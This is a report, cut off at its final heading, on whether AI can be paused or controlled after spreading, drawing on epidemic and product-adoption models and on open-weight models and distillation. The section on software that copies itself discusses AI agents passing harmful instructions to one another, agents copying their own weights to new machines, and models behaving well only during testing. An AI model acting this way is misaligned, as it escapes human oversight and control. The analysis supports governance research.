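# AI governance and pandemic response: can a powerful technology be paused, regulated or centrally managed after it has spread?

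## What is being compared, and the terms needed to compare it

Governments can respond to something harmful that spreads by halting the activity that spreads it, rationing something it needs, recalling it, or preparing people to live with it. Health authorities tried several of these measures against COVID-19. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether any of them could be used to pause, regulate or centrally manage a powerful technology that many people already have. They often compare AI to the epidemic because both spread quickly, cross borders and are hard to call back.

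Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the ability to make it, to more people, firms and states. AI diffuses in at least three separate ways, so the "it" in this report's question is ambiguous. More people use AI products, more people and firms possess AI models, and more firms, though still few, can build models stronger than the existing ones. A measure that fails completely against one kind of diffusion can still work against another.

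### Use, possession and the ability to build

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a long list of numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the model large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Both training and inference take computing power, or compute, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes vastly more compute than answering a single question.

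Use is the easiest of the three to see. In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, up 1.5 percentage points in three months, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Much of this use runs through hosted models, which stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed provider. Users never hold the weights, so the company can withdraw access without having to track down copies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in mid-2026 the AI company Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and later restored them. Withdrawing access becomes more disruptive as use grows. Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist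 at the University of Toronto, pointed out in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that cutting off compute also stops all the legitimate work that businesses and institutions have handed over to AI.

Possession is different, because anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and, with suitable hardware, run it without asking the developer. Some models are only partly open. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* gives the examples of a developer who publishes the code for running a model but keeps the weights, and of one who shares the weights under a restrictive licence. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama-1 did within days of its debut in March 2023. A company has no practical way to recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied, and safeguards inside the model do not help much, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply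 train the safeguards away. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* puts downloadable models only a few months behind the frontier.

The ability to build stronger models spreads more slowly, because it requires chips, engineers and a great deal of money. Someone who downloads a model can run and modify it, but still lacks the data centre needed to build a stronger one. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, noted that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary compute, and that private firms built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. The few who can build such models are therefore mostly companies.

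The distinction matters for chip controls, which directly affect who can train the next model but do little about existing models, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips. Mustafa Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer use this point in *The AI power paradox* (2023) to argue against relying on export controls. Klyman and Piliero start from the same fact but are somewhat more hopeful. They think a regime could limit who builds cutting-edge models, but that stopping the spread of finished ones will be "next to impossible". Suspending a hosted model has roughly the opposite effect, because users lose access at once while the developer keeps the weights, chips and staff.

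People often say that AI is "already out there", which is true of its use and of many models. But the most important question for a pause is whether the ability to build better models has also spread.

### Pause, pacing, regulation and central management

A pause means not training models more capable than those that exist, either for a set time or until some condition is met. In the best-known request for one, an open letter of March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Such a pause leaves existing models running. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a longer one, suggested by more than two dozen researchers in October 2026. Chip makers would stop producing chips capable of training frontier models for perhaps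 ten years and instead produce chips that can only do inference, so that people could keep using AI throughout.

Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. The term became common in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, because society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for an actual slowdown, with independent evaluators working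 inside the companies. Pacing is a vaguer idea than a pause, because it is much harder to say what would count as going too fast than what would count as breaking a pause.

Regulation here means binding rules on how firms develop, release or use AI while those activities continue. An example is compulsory risk assessment before release, which Klyman and Piliero would model on the rules for research with dangerous pathogens.

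Under central management, a single authority owns or licenses the critical activity or input. The United States tried this with nuclear technology. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, recounts how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave one federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, ending an American monopoly on nuclear weapons that some policymakers had expected to last indefinitely. Vermeer suspects that a monopoly over frontier AI would be similarly unrealistic. Central management can also take the weaker form of an international agency that inspects and licenses, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested for AI.

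### Who compared AI with epidemics, and why

The comparison became prominent on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The statement is about how much attention the risk deserves, and does not imply that AI spreads like a disease or that the same measures would work on both. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, drew a closer parallel in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that he wanted institutions for AI in place before a similar surprise.

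The claim about spread owes more to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI and who also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. His book *The Coming Wave* describes a "containment problem", in which the makers of a technology quickly lose control over what happens to it once it is in the world. *FROM THE PAGE* (Suleyman, 2025), an excerpt from the book, defines containment as the power to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology, whether it is still in development or already in use. His evidence is historical, and his main example in *Containment for AI* (2024) is the printing press. Europe had one press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial and uneasy exception.

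Suleyman took his model of "containment" from the Cold War, although the word also suggests epidemiology. He mentions pathogens only in passing, as one of the few things that do belong in a sealed box. His recommendations go beyond stopping the spread of a technology and include safety engineering, licensing, treaties and changes in how companies work. He has called containment almost impossible in many respects and added, in Roland Berger's *AI and society*, that it must be possible all the same.

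Suleyman's historical argument has a weakness. His rule covers "foundational" technologies, and a technology only looks foundational after it has spread everywhere, so inventions that governments or professions held back would mostly be left out. The record he cites is good evidence that useful things tend to spread in the long run, but weaker evidence about whether anyone could delay a particular one by five or ten years.

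Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, used the pandemic comparison in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* to argue that the US government should prepare for AI emergencies. US policy at the time relied on evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but nobody had decided what the government would do if a model failed one. For pandemics, Congress had created a White House office that clarifies which agency does what, runs drills and advises the president directly, and Wasil wanted something similar for AI. This use of the comparison seems fairly robust, since planning ahead and knowing who is in charge help in most emergencies, whatever causes them.

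Others have used COVID-19 simply as a warning about complacency. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, likened the moment to February 2020, a few weeks before the lockdowns. The columnist Thomas Friedman made a similar comparison in September 2026. People disagree about how good a guide COVID-19 is to the pace of AI.

### What an argument by analogy can show

In an argument by analogy, we observe that two cases share some traits and infer that something else true of the first is probably true of the second. The strength of the inference depends on whether the shared traits produced the result in the first case. Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on fissionable material, weapons tests and missiles, which inspectors can find and count. The nuclear precedent is informative if AI depends on something equally countable. The fact that many people find both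 technologies frightening is little evidence that AI can be controlled in the same way.

Vermeer's study is a useful model for comparing technologies with some discipline. He picked four because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance for AI and because they differ from one another in important ways. He rated each on a short list of traits.

| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
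|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of the 1970s) |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets open to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He drew conditional conclusions from these ratings. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may fit. If it poses minimal risks, the light, largely private governance of the internet would be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he would look to genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies worked out shared norms, and would be wary of repeating the US government's failed attempt to restrict encryption software.

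Vermeer presented these as alternative futures, but by late 2026 two of them seem to hold at once. Building a frontier model still looks like the expensive, hardware-bound case, while having a slightly older one looks like the cheap case. This suggests that no single precedent will fit AI as a whole.

The method has limits that Vermeer acknowledged. The four cases were chosen because people already cite them, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Klyman and Piliero also mention researchers at the University of Cambridge who suggested 55 different analogies for AI, so a writer who wants to show that control is hopeless, or easy, can usually find one that supports the claim. An analogy can suggest which mechanism to look for and which failure to expect, but showing that the mechanism exists in the new case requires evidence about that case.

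### Where biological and AI risks come apart

Pathogens attack bodies. Medicine has studied human bodies for centuries, and they change very slowly and have immune systems. The attack surface of AI, meaning the set of things through which it could do harm, is much broader. It includes bodies, if someone uses a model to help design a weapon, but also computer networks, power grids, financial markets, courts and elections. Few of these have anything like an immune system. Wasil similarly observed that all pandemic threats involve biological agents, which scientists understand fairly well, while AI threats range from misuse by terrorists to loss of control over systems that even their makers do not understand.

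Protection against disease is also older and far better developed. Countries have health services and laboratories whose staff have spent decades reducing accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Doctors must report certain diseases, and they know which authority to tell. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms have safety standards, which researchers mostly follow, partly because their own lives depend on it.

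These differences make AI look harder to govern than disease, but at least one other makes it look easier. A frontier model needs specialised chips, large data centres and companies with bank accounts and legal addresses, whereas a virus needs only hosts. Pedro Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* objects on similar grounds that COVID-19 spread regardless of human institutions, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation and liability law.

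The contrast in rules has also narrowed. In early 2024 AI firms had no common standard for which incidents to report or to whom, hardly any binding safety requirements applied to the most capable models, and many researchers opposed having any. Since then the European Union has passed its AI Act, and the European Commission's powers to enforce it began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that some risk-management practices were becoming legal requirements, but only in a small number of jurisdictions, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* (2026). The July letter suggests that opinion inside the companies has also shifted, although its signatories wrote that the world still lacks the tools to pace AI deliberately. The US government had no settled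 procedure for dangerous models in 2024. In the early summer of 2026 it restricted some frontier models and released others, by Nolan's account with few rules and little transparency.

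## How a disease spreads and how a technology spreads

A measure that stops epidemics will stop a technology only if it acts on something the two have in common. Epidemiologists and marketing researchers describe the spread of diseases and technologies with closely related equations, so it is possible to say fairly exactly how the two kinds of spread are alike and how they differ.

### When an outbreak grows and when it shrinks

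The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Epidemiologists write R0 for the value at the start, when nobody is immune or has taken precautions, and R for the value at any later time.

R is roughly the number of contacts an infected person has per day, times the chance that a contact passes on the infection, times the number of days the person stays infectious. Cutting contacts by some percentage therefore cuts R by the same percentage. Suppose R is 3 and a government reduces contacts by 60%. R falls to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the outbreak still grows. If the government manages 70%, R falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If one round of infections has 100 cases, the tenth round after it would have about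 620 with the 60% cut and about 35 with the 70% cut.

A measure that lowers R but leaves it above 1 still slows the outbreak. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, put the doubling time of a growing outbreak at roughly ln(2) × Tg / (R0 − 1), where ln(2) is about 0.69 and Tg is the average time between a person becoming infected and infecting others. With R in place of R0 and a Tg of five days, cases double every 1.7 days when R is 3 and every 17 days when R is 1.2. This tenfold slowdown helps a lot if a vaccine is on the way, and much less if nobody uses the extra time.

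Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, point out that R0 depends on how people live and mix as well as on the germ, and that estimates for measles alone run from 3.7 to 203.3. R0 also does not measure how fast a disease spreads, since the next infection may follow within a day or after months. Anyone quoting an "R" for AI would therefore have to specify what is spreading, among whom and under what rules.

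The standard model behind these numbers divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered (hence "SIR"), where recovered people can neither catch the disease again nor pass it on. Write S and I for the susceptible and infected shares of the population. On each day:

- New infections amount to q × S × I, where q is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible.
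- Recoveries amount to r × I, where r is the share of infected people who recover per day.

The infected share grows as long as qSI is larger than rI, which means (q/r) × S is above 1. The ratio q/r is R0. If q is 0.6 and r is 0.2, people stay infectious for five days on average and R0 is 3. At first S is close to 1 and growth is exponential. S falls as more people are infected, and when it reaches one third, each infected person infects only one other and the outbreak peaks. The many people infected at the peak go on infecting others, and without any intervention, about 94% of the population will have had the disease by the end.

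### How much immunity is enough

The same condition gives the share of people who must be immune beforehand to prevent an outbreak. If a share v is immune, R falls to R0 × (1 − v), which is below 1 when v is greater than 1 − 1/R0. Epidemiologists call 1 − 1/R0 the herd immunity threshold. *Herd Immunity*, by Fine, Eames and Heymann, gives the example of an R0 of 4. If three quarters of the population is immune, three of the four people whom each case would have infected are protected, and each case leads to one more. For an R0 of 3, the threshold is 67%.

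The formula assumes that people mix at random and that immunity is perfect. If a vaccine blocks only a share E of transmission, the required coverage rises to (1 − 1/R0)/E. With an R0 of 3, a vaccine that blocks 80% of transmission has to reach 83% of people, and one that blocks 60% can't end the outbreak even if everybody takes it. A cluster of unvaccinated people who mostly meet each other can also sustain an outbreak in a country that is above the threshold overall. Fine and colleagues therefore advise health managers to aim to vaccinate everyone and to be wary of the threshold.

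Even so, the threshold means that partial compliance can end an epidemic completely. At an R0 of 3, nearly a third of the population can stay unprotected and the disease still disappears. Much of the disagreement about controlling AI is over whether partial compliance could also be enough to control a technology.

### Why isolation stopped SARS and would not have stopped HIV

A new disease usually has no vaccine. The obvious alternative is to isolate people once they fall ill, and Fraser and colleagues worked out when this is enough. They introduced a second number, θ (theta), for the proportion of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or from people who never have any. If isolation works with effectiveness e, R falls from R0 to R0 × (1 − e + eθ). With perfect isolation this is R0 × θ, so isolation alone can end an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R0, which means that patients infect,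 on average, fewer than one other person while they have no symptoms.

With an R0 of 3, as before, perfect isolation brings R down to 0.3 if 10% of transmission precedes symptoms. If 50% does, R stays at 1.5 and the outbreak grows. If 10% does but isolation is only 75% effective, R is 0.975, just below the threshold of 1 needed for the outbreak to shrink.

They then estimated both numbers for four viruses from published studies.

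| Disease | R0 | θ | What the model implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | Isolation may fail alone, but works with contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | At most 21, no lower bound for a new strain | 30 to 50% | Very hard to control even with 90% quarantine and tracing |
| HIV | Above 1, at most about 5 | 80 to 100% | Isolation and tracing would have done little early on |

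SARS and HIV have overlapping R0 values, so if contagiousness were all that mattered, they should have been about equally hard to stop. SARS patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. People with HIV can pass on the virus for years before they have any reason to suspect they have it. The calculations assume the best case, in which patients are isolated as soon as symptoms appear. Any delay has the same effect as a higher θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms.

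COVID-19 fits the pattern. The SARS epidemic of 2002–2004 killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues say in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that a key reason COVID-19 was not contained in the same way is that a substantial proportion of infections come from people without symptoms. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate that between a third and a half of transmission occurs before symptoms, based on 40 pairs of patients in which one had infected the other. The same study notes that θ, the share of transmission without symptoms, changes during an outbreak. Suppose R0 is 3 and θ is 40%, so that each person infects 1.2 others before symptoms and 1.8 after. If doctors then prevent 90% of the later infections, the outbreak becomes smaller but harder to detect,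 because 87% of the remaining infections are passed on before symptoms.

### What would count as a symptom in an AI model

For an AI model, a symptom would be any observable sign of danger, such as a failed safety test, an unexpected action or a case of misuse. The closest equivalent to transmission is the point at which a copy can no longer be recalled. In this analogy, θ would be the share of copies that people obtain before anyone recognises the danger.

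On this definition, a hosted model has a θ close to zero unless someone steals the weights. The developer can discover a fault months after launch and still withdraw the model, though this doesn't undo harm already done. An open-weight model is closer to HIV. People start downloading it on the day of release, before users have discovered many of its problems. Trying to withdraw it after that, like isolating HIV patients once they have symptoms, achieves almost nothing, so nearly all the useful work has to happen before release.

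In an epidemic, testing can partly replace symptoms as a way to find out who is infected. Thompson and colleagues note that mass testing during COVID-19 found infected people who felt well. The natural counterpart for AI is safety evaluation before release, which is probably less reliable than a swab test. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) stress in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that developers can forecast a model's average performance fairly well but not which specific abilities it will acquire. People who download a model can also modify it or connect it to new tools, so some dangers may arise only after the evaluation. A model that behaved well only during testing would be like a carrier without symptoms.

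AI has one large advantage over a virus, because the developer decides when it starts to spread. A company can offer a model in hosted form for six months, watch what goes wrong, and only then publish the weights. It can thus choose to see problems before the model spreads, a choice no health authority has with a virus. The advantage disappears if competitors publish comparable weights in the meantime.

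Kolt and colleagues also point out that lockdowns and border closures work best early, when officials know least, and may no longer be effective once the facts are known. They think the same could be true of AI technologies that spread quickly, so the case for strong intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates. This seems right for finished models that anyone can copy, but less clearly so for the ability to build better ones, because a late measure could still affect every model that doesn't exist yet.

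Thompson and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "control": eliminating a pathogen from an area, keeping R below 1, and keeping severe cases below some tolerable level. COVID-19 still circulates, but in vaccinated populations it may be under control in the third sense. People who argue that AI is already beyond control because nobody can recall an open-weight model are using something like the first sense. They may be right in that sense, but their argument doesn't show that AI is beyond control in the other two.

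### The Bass model of adoption

The standard model of how new products spread comes from Bass (1969), a marketing researcher at Purdue University. Its equation is

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, M is the number who ever will, and dN/dt is the rate of new adoptions. The last bracket is the number of people who have yet to adopt. Each of them adopts at a rate of p + qN/M, where p is influence from outside, such as advertising, and qN/M is influence from existing adopters, which grows with N. When a product is new, N is zero, so all adoptions are due to p.

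For consumer products, p is typically about 0.03 and q about 0.38 per year. In a market of one million eventual buyers, sales start at around 30,000 a year, reach about 110,000 a year when half the buyers have adopted, and peak after roughly six years. Bass tested the model on sales records for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the height and timing of the sales peak well.

If p is zero, the equation becomes dN/dt = q(N/M)(M − N). N/M is the share of people who have adopted the product, which corresponds to I, and (M − N)/M is the share who haven't, which corresponds to S. Dividing both sides by M gives dI/dt = qSI, which is the earlier epidemic model without recovery. So an epidemic that nobody recovers from and a product that sells only by word of mouth follow the same S-shaped curve.

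The mathematician Gadi Fibich combined the SIR and Bass models, with adoption at the rate S(p + qI) and recovery at the rate rI. A "recovered" adopter still has the product but no longer influences others. Fibich gives the example of solar panel owners, whose effect on neighbours fades after several months. The combined equations reduce to the SIR model when p is zero and to the Bass model when r is zero.

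In the SIR model, an outbreak dies out if people recover fast enough relative to how fast they infect others. *Bass-SIR model for diffusion of new products* (Fibich, 2016) shows that no such threshold exists when p is above zero. However weak the word of mouth, the share of eventual buyers who have adopted by time t is at least 1 − e^(−pt), which approaches 100% as t grows. With the typical values above, half the market adopts within about six and a half years. Even if a government could suppress all imitation (q = 0), half the market would still adopt within about 23 years.

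A measure that reduces contact between people can therefore end an epidemic, but it can only delay the spread of a product that keeps arriving from outside. A delay of 16 years would be a considerable achievement in AI, so this isn't an argument against trying, but it does suggest that the other two quantities, p and M, deserve more attention. A government can lower p by restricting sales and advertising. It can lower M, which Fibich emphasises is only the number of people who would ever adopt, through prices, licences or liability. Bass took M as given, as a company planning its sales might, but a regulator can partly choose it.

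### Where adoption stops resembling infection

People catch a disease without choosing to, but they adopt a technology because they expect to benefit. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2016) distinguishes three reasons why adoption may spread. Under contagion, as in the Bass model, people adopt when they come into contact with an adopter. Under a social threshold, they adopt when enough others have. Under social learning, they adopt once the results of earlier adopters convince them that the technology is worth having.

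These mechanisms respond to different policies. Reducing contact works against contagion. If people are learning from results, adoption depends on how good the product is, so a regulator would have to change the payoff or the information about it. Adoption can also stall without intervention when firms wait for enough others to adopt first. Suppose 10% of firms would adopt a tool unprompted, and another 10% would follow once they saw that first group. If all the remaining firms need to see more than 20% adopt, adoption stops there. A developer that would stop training stronger models only if most of its rivals stopped also has a threshold, and in that situation most developers could end up either continuing or stopping.

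Young also gives a reason not to infer how a technology spreads from the shape of its adoption curve. In any contagion model, however much people differ, growth can't accelerate once half the population has adopted, whereas under the other two mechanisms it can. Yet he plots two S-shaped curves that are hard to tell apart by eye, one from a Bass model and one that no contagion process could generate. The rapid growth in AI users looks like an epidemic curve, but so would the growth of almost any successful product, and the resemblance is very weak evidence about which measures would slow AI's spread.

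AI probably spreads mainly because it benefits its users. *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2014) shows mathematically that an innovation spreads quickly through a network of any size or structure if adopters gain enough from it. This makes restricting AI politically different from controlling an epidemic. During an epidemic most people want to avoid infection, so the authorities and the public want broadly the same thing, even if they disagree about how much people should sacrifice for it. A government that restricts a useful technology is asking people to give up something they want, and should expect more evasion.

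Infection also needs a chain of encounters, which takes time and gives health workers something to trace and interrupt. A model's weights can spread without such a chain once they are published, because everybody with an internet connection can download a copy on the first day. The number of downloads depends on interest and hardware, and there is no generation time. In the Bass model, a public release corresponds to a very large p, the coefficient of innovation. Contact tracing has no equivalent, since the source is one public web page and the people who downloaded from it needn't have met.

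The difference that matters most for control is that a single developer can supply the whole world by publishing its model's weights. Epidemics do have superspreaders, and Thompson and colleagues note that for a range of pathogens, a small proportion of infected people cause a high proportion of new infections. But a superspreader can infect only the people within reach, and the herd immunity threshold means that a country can tolerate many people who ignore the rules. Compliance that would end almost any epidemic is not enough to contain a model. Suppose 20 developers each hold a comparable model, and each is 99% likely to keep it from getting out. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy escapes is 18%. At 95% reliability, it is 64%.

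By the same arithmetic, with three developers instead of 20, each 99% reliable, the chance of an escape falls to 3%. The calculation is crude, because rivals watch each other and their decisions aren't independent, but it suggests that a control regime depends heavily on how many firms can build the model and how soon others catch up. Targeted vaccination is similar. Fine and colleagues describe a population in which only a high-risk group drives the outbreak, so protecting 80% of that group is enough and no one else needs the vaccine. AI developers are a much smaller and more visible group than any that a vaccination programme has to find.

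Finally, infected people usually recover, so a temporary measure can have a permanent result. If R stays below 1 for long enough, the last patients recover, and the disease is gone from that population when the restrictions end. Model weights on a hard disk, however, don't expire. Users can cancel a subscription to a hosted model, but they don't gain any immunity that would stop them from adopting the next one, and firms that have reorganised their work around AI are unlikely to forget how useful it was. A pause in AI therefore can't work by waiting for existing copies to die out. Any lasting effect has to come from what people do during the pause or from models that developers never build. Old models do become less important once much better ones exist, but a pause on new models would slow that process.

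### Software that copies itself

The epidemic model applies literally to one kind of software, the computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without anyone choosing to install it. Machines with the flaw that the worm exploits are the susceptible population, and patching the flaw makes a machine immune.

The Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and doubled every 8.5 seconds during its first minute, according to CAIDA (2003), an internet-measurement group in San Diego. Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and SDSC, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, put the observed total at more than 75,000. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, or about two and a half minutes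 at Slammer's initial pace. Reaching Code Red's total from one machine would take more than 11 hours at Code Red's pace.

Slammer's early growth matched a simple model of random spread extremely well, until it abruptly slowed. By then the worm was making over 55 million connection attempts per second, and parts of the internet had no capacity left to carry more, even though there were still vulnerable machines to infect. Some networks shut down under the load. The worm spread too fast for officials to intervene, so the damage depended mostly on how many machines their owners had already patched. In Fraser's terms, whether symptoms come before transmission makes little difference if the entire outbreak ends before officials can meet to discuss it.

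An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks over many steps, for example by writing code or sending messages. Researchers have studied two kinds of spread that could occur through such agents. In the first, each agent reads a harmful instruction and passes it to another, while the models stay where they are. In the second, an agent copies its own weights and software to new computers.

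The spread of an instruction from agent to agent fits the epidemic model fairly directly. R would be the number of other agents that an affected agent contacts while it remains affected, times the share that follow the instruction. Kolt and colleagues warn that a weakness to one type of attack can extend across different models and agents with a similar design. Since many agents run on a handful of models, one attack could work on a large share of them. This concentration also helps defenders, because a provider that corrects a hosted model protects every agent that uses it at once. The owners of the machines that Slammer infected had to patch each one separately.

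An agent that copied itself would face tighter constraints than a worm. Worms like Slammer are tiny and run on ordinary computers, while the weights of a capable model need a lot of storage, and expensive chips to run at a useful speed. The susceptible population is therefore much smaller, each transfer takes longer, and somebody pays for the hardware and may notice the bill. Smaller and more efficient models would loosen these limits. A capable agent might also look for new ways to spread when the old ones were blocked, whereas Slammer relied on one fixed flaw. Pathogens do something similar through mutation. Thompson and colleagues cite the Alpha variant of COVID-19, which led to a surge of cases and stricter measures in the United Kingdom.

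## How AI capability reaches new developers and users

Apart from self-copying agents, AI capability spreads because people pass it on or work it out for themselves. Someone who lacks a capability can download a model that has it, train a model on a stronger model's outputs, learn from published research or new staff, steal the weights, or wait until building such a model becomes affordable. These routes differ greatly in speed and in what the newcomer must still supply.

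### Downloading a model and running it

Publishing a model's weights immediately gives everyone the finished model, but usually not the instructions for making another. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the full recipe for the training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

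Even when a model's weights are published, running it can take more hardware than most people have. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The published files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Running K3 with vLLM, a program for running models, requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and serving many customers requires several machines. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 chips or more. In a report that is partly advocacy for open models, Mozilla concedes that most people who have K3 can't run it.

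People with less hardware have to use weaker models. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

People who don't own the hardware to run an AI model can rent it or pay a company that already runs the model, which makes hardware a weaker barrier. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a Mozilla estimate that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in three years. Harmful uses can be cheap too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese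 company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, on users who had not yet received the fixes. A hosting company can refuse a customer, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can become a host, so restricting an open model after release would mean restricting every host.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer who does this doesn't get the stronger model's weights, and so still needs a decent model of their own, the chips to train it, and a very large number of outputs.

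Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, transfers narrow skills more easily than broad ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it. One with about a fifth of R1's active parameters scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on a test of difficult science questions, against 71.5%. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is patchy, but concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance severalfold.

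Much of the public evidence on how rivals use distillation comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it sells the model being copied and supports export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese progress comes partly from distillation and is therefore poor evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026),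 Anthropic was accusing seven developers by September, and one campaign by Alibaba had involved 151 million exchanges.

Anthropic identified the companies mainly from internet addresses and account data, which outsiders can't easily check, though it says industry partners corroborated some of its findings. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it collected only a little over 1 billion. Distillation from Claude could therefore have contributed a lot to MiniMax's models. But even if Anthropic's attributions are right, it looks like a weak explanation for DeepSeek's, unless DeepSeek also used other models or accounts that Anthropic missed.

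The director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 but offered the public no proof, according to ignacyr in *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*. Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train such a model. That is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build K3 from Fable 5's outputs from the start, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on those outputs or earlier training on older Claude models. Developers who object to distillation usually allege a breach of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement because the law is unsettled, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) explains.

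A developer can make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company concentrated on hiding the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which distillers value most. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic can presumably count only the harvesting it detects, and where the true figure falls in that range matters a lot. If distillers had been harvesting 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, still more than enough to distil a model like R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion.

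### Research, staff and theft

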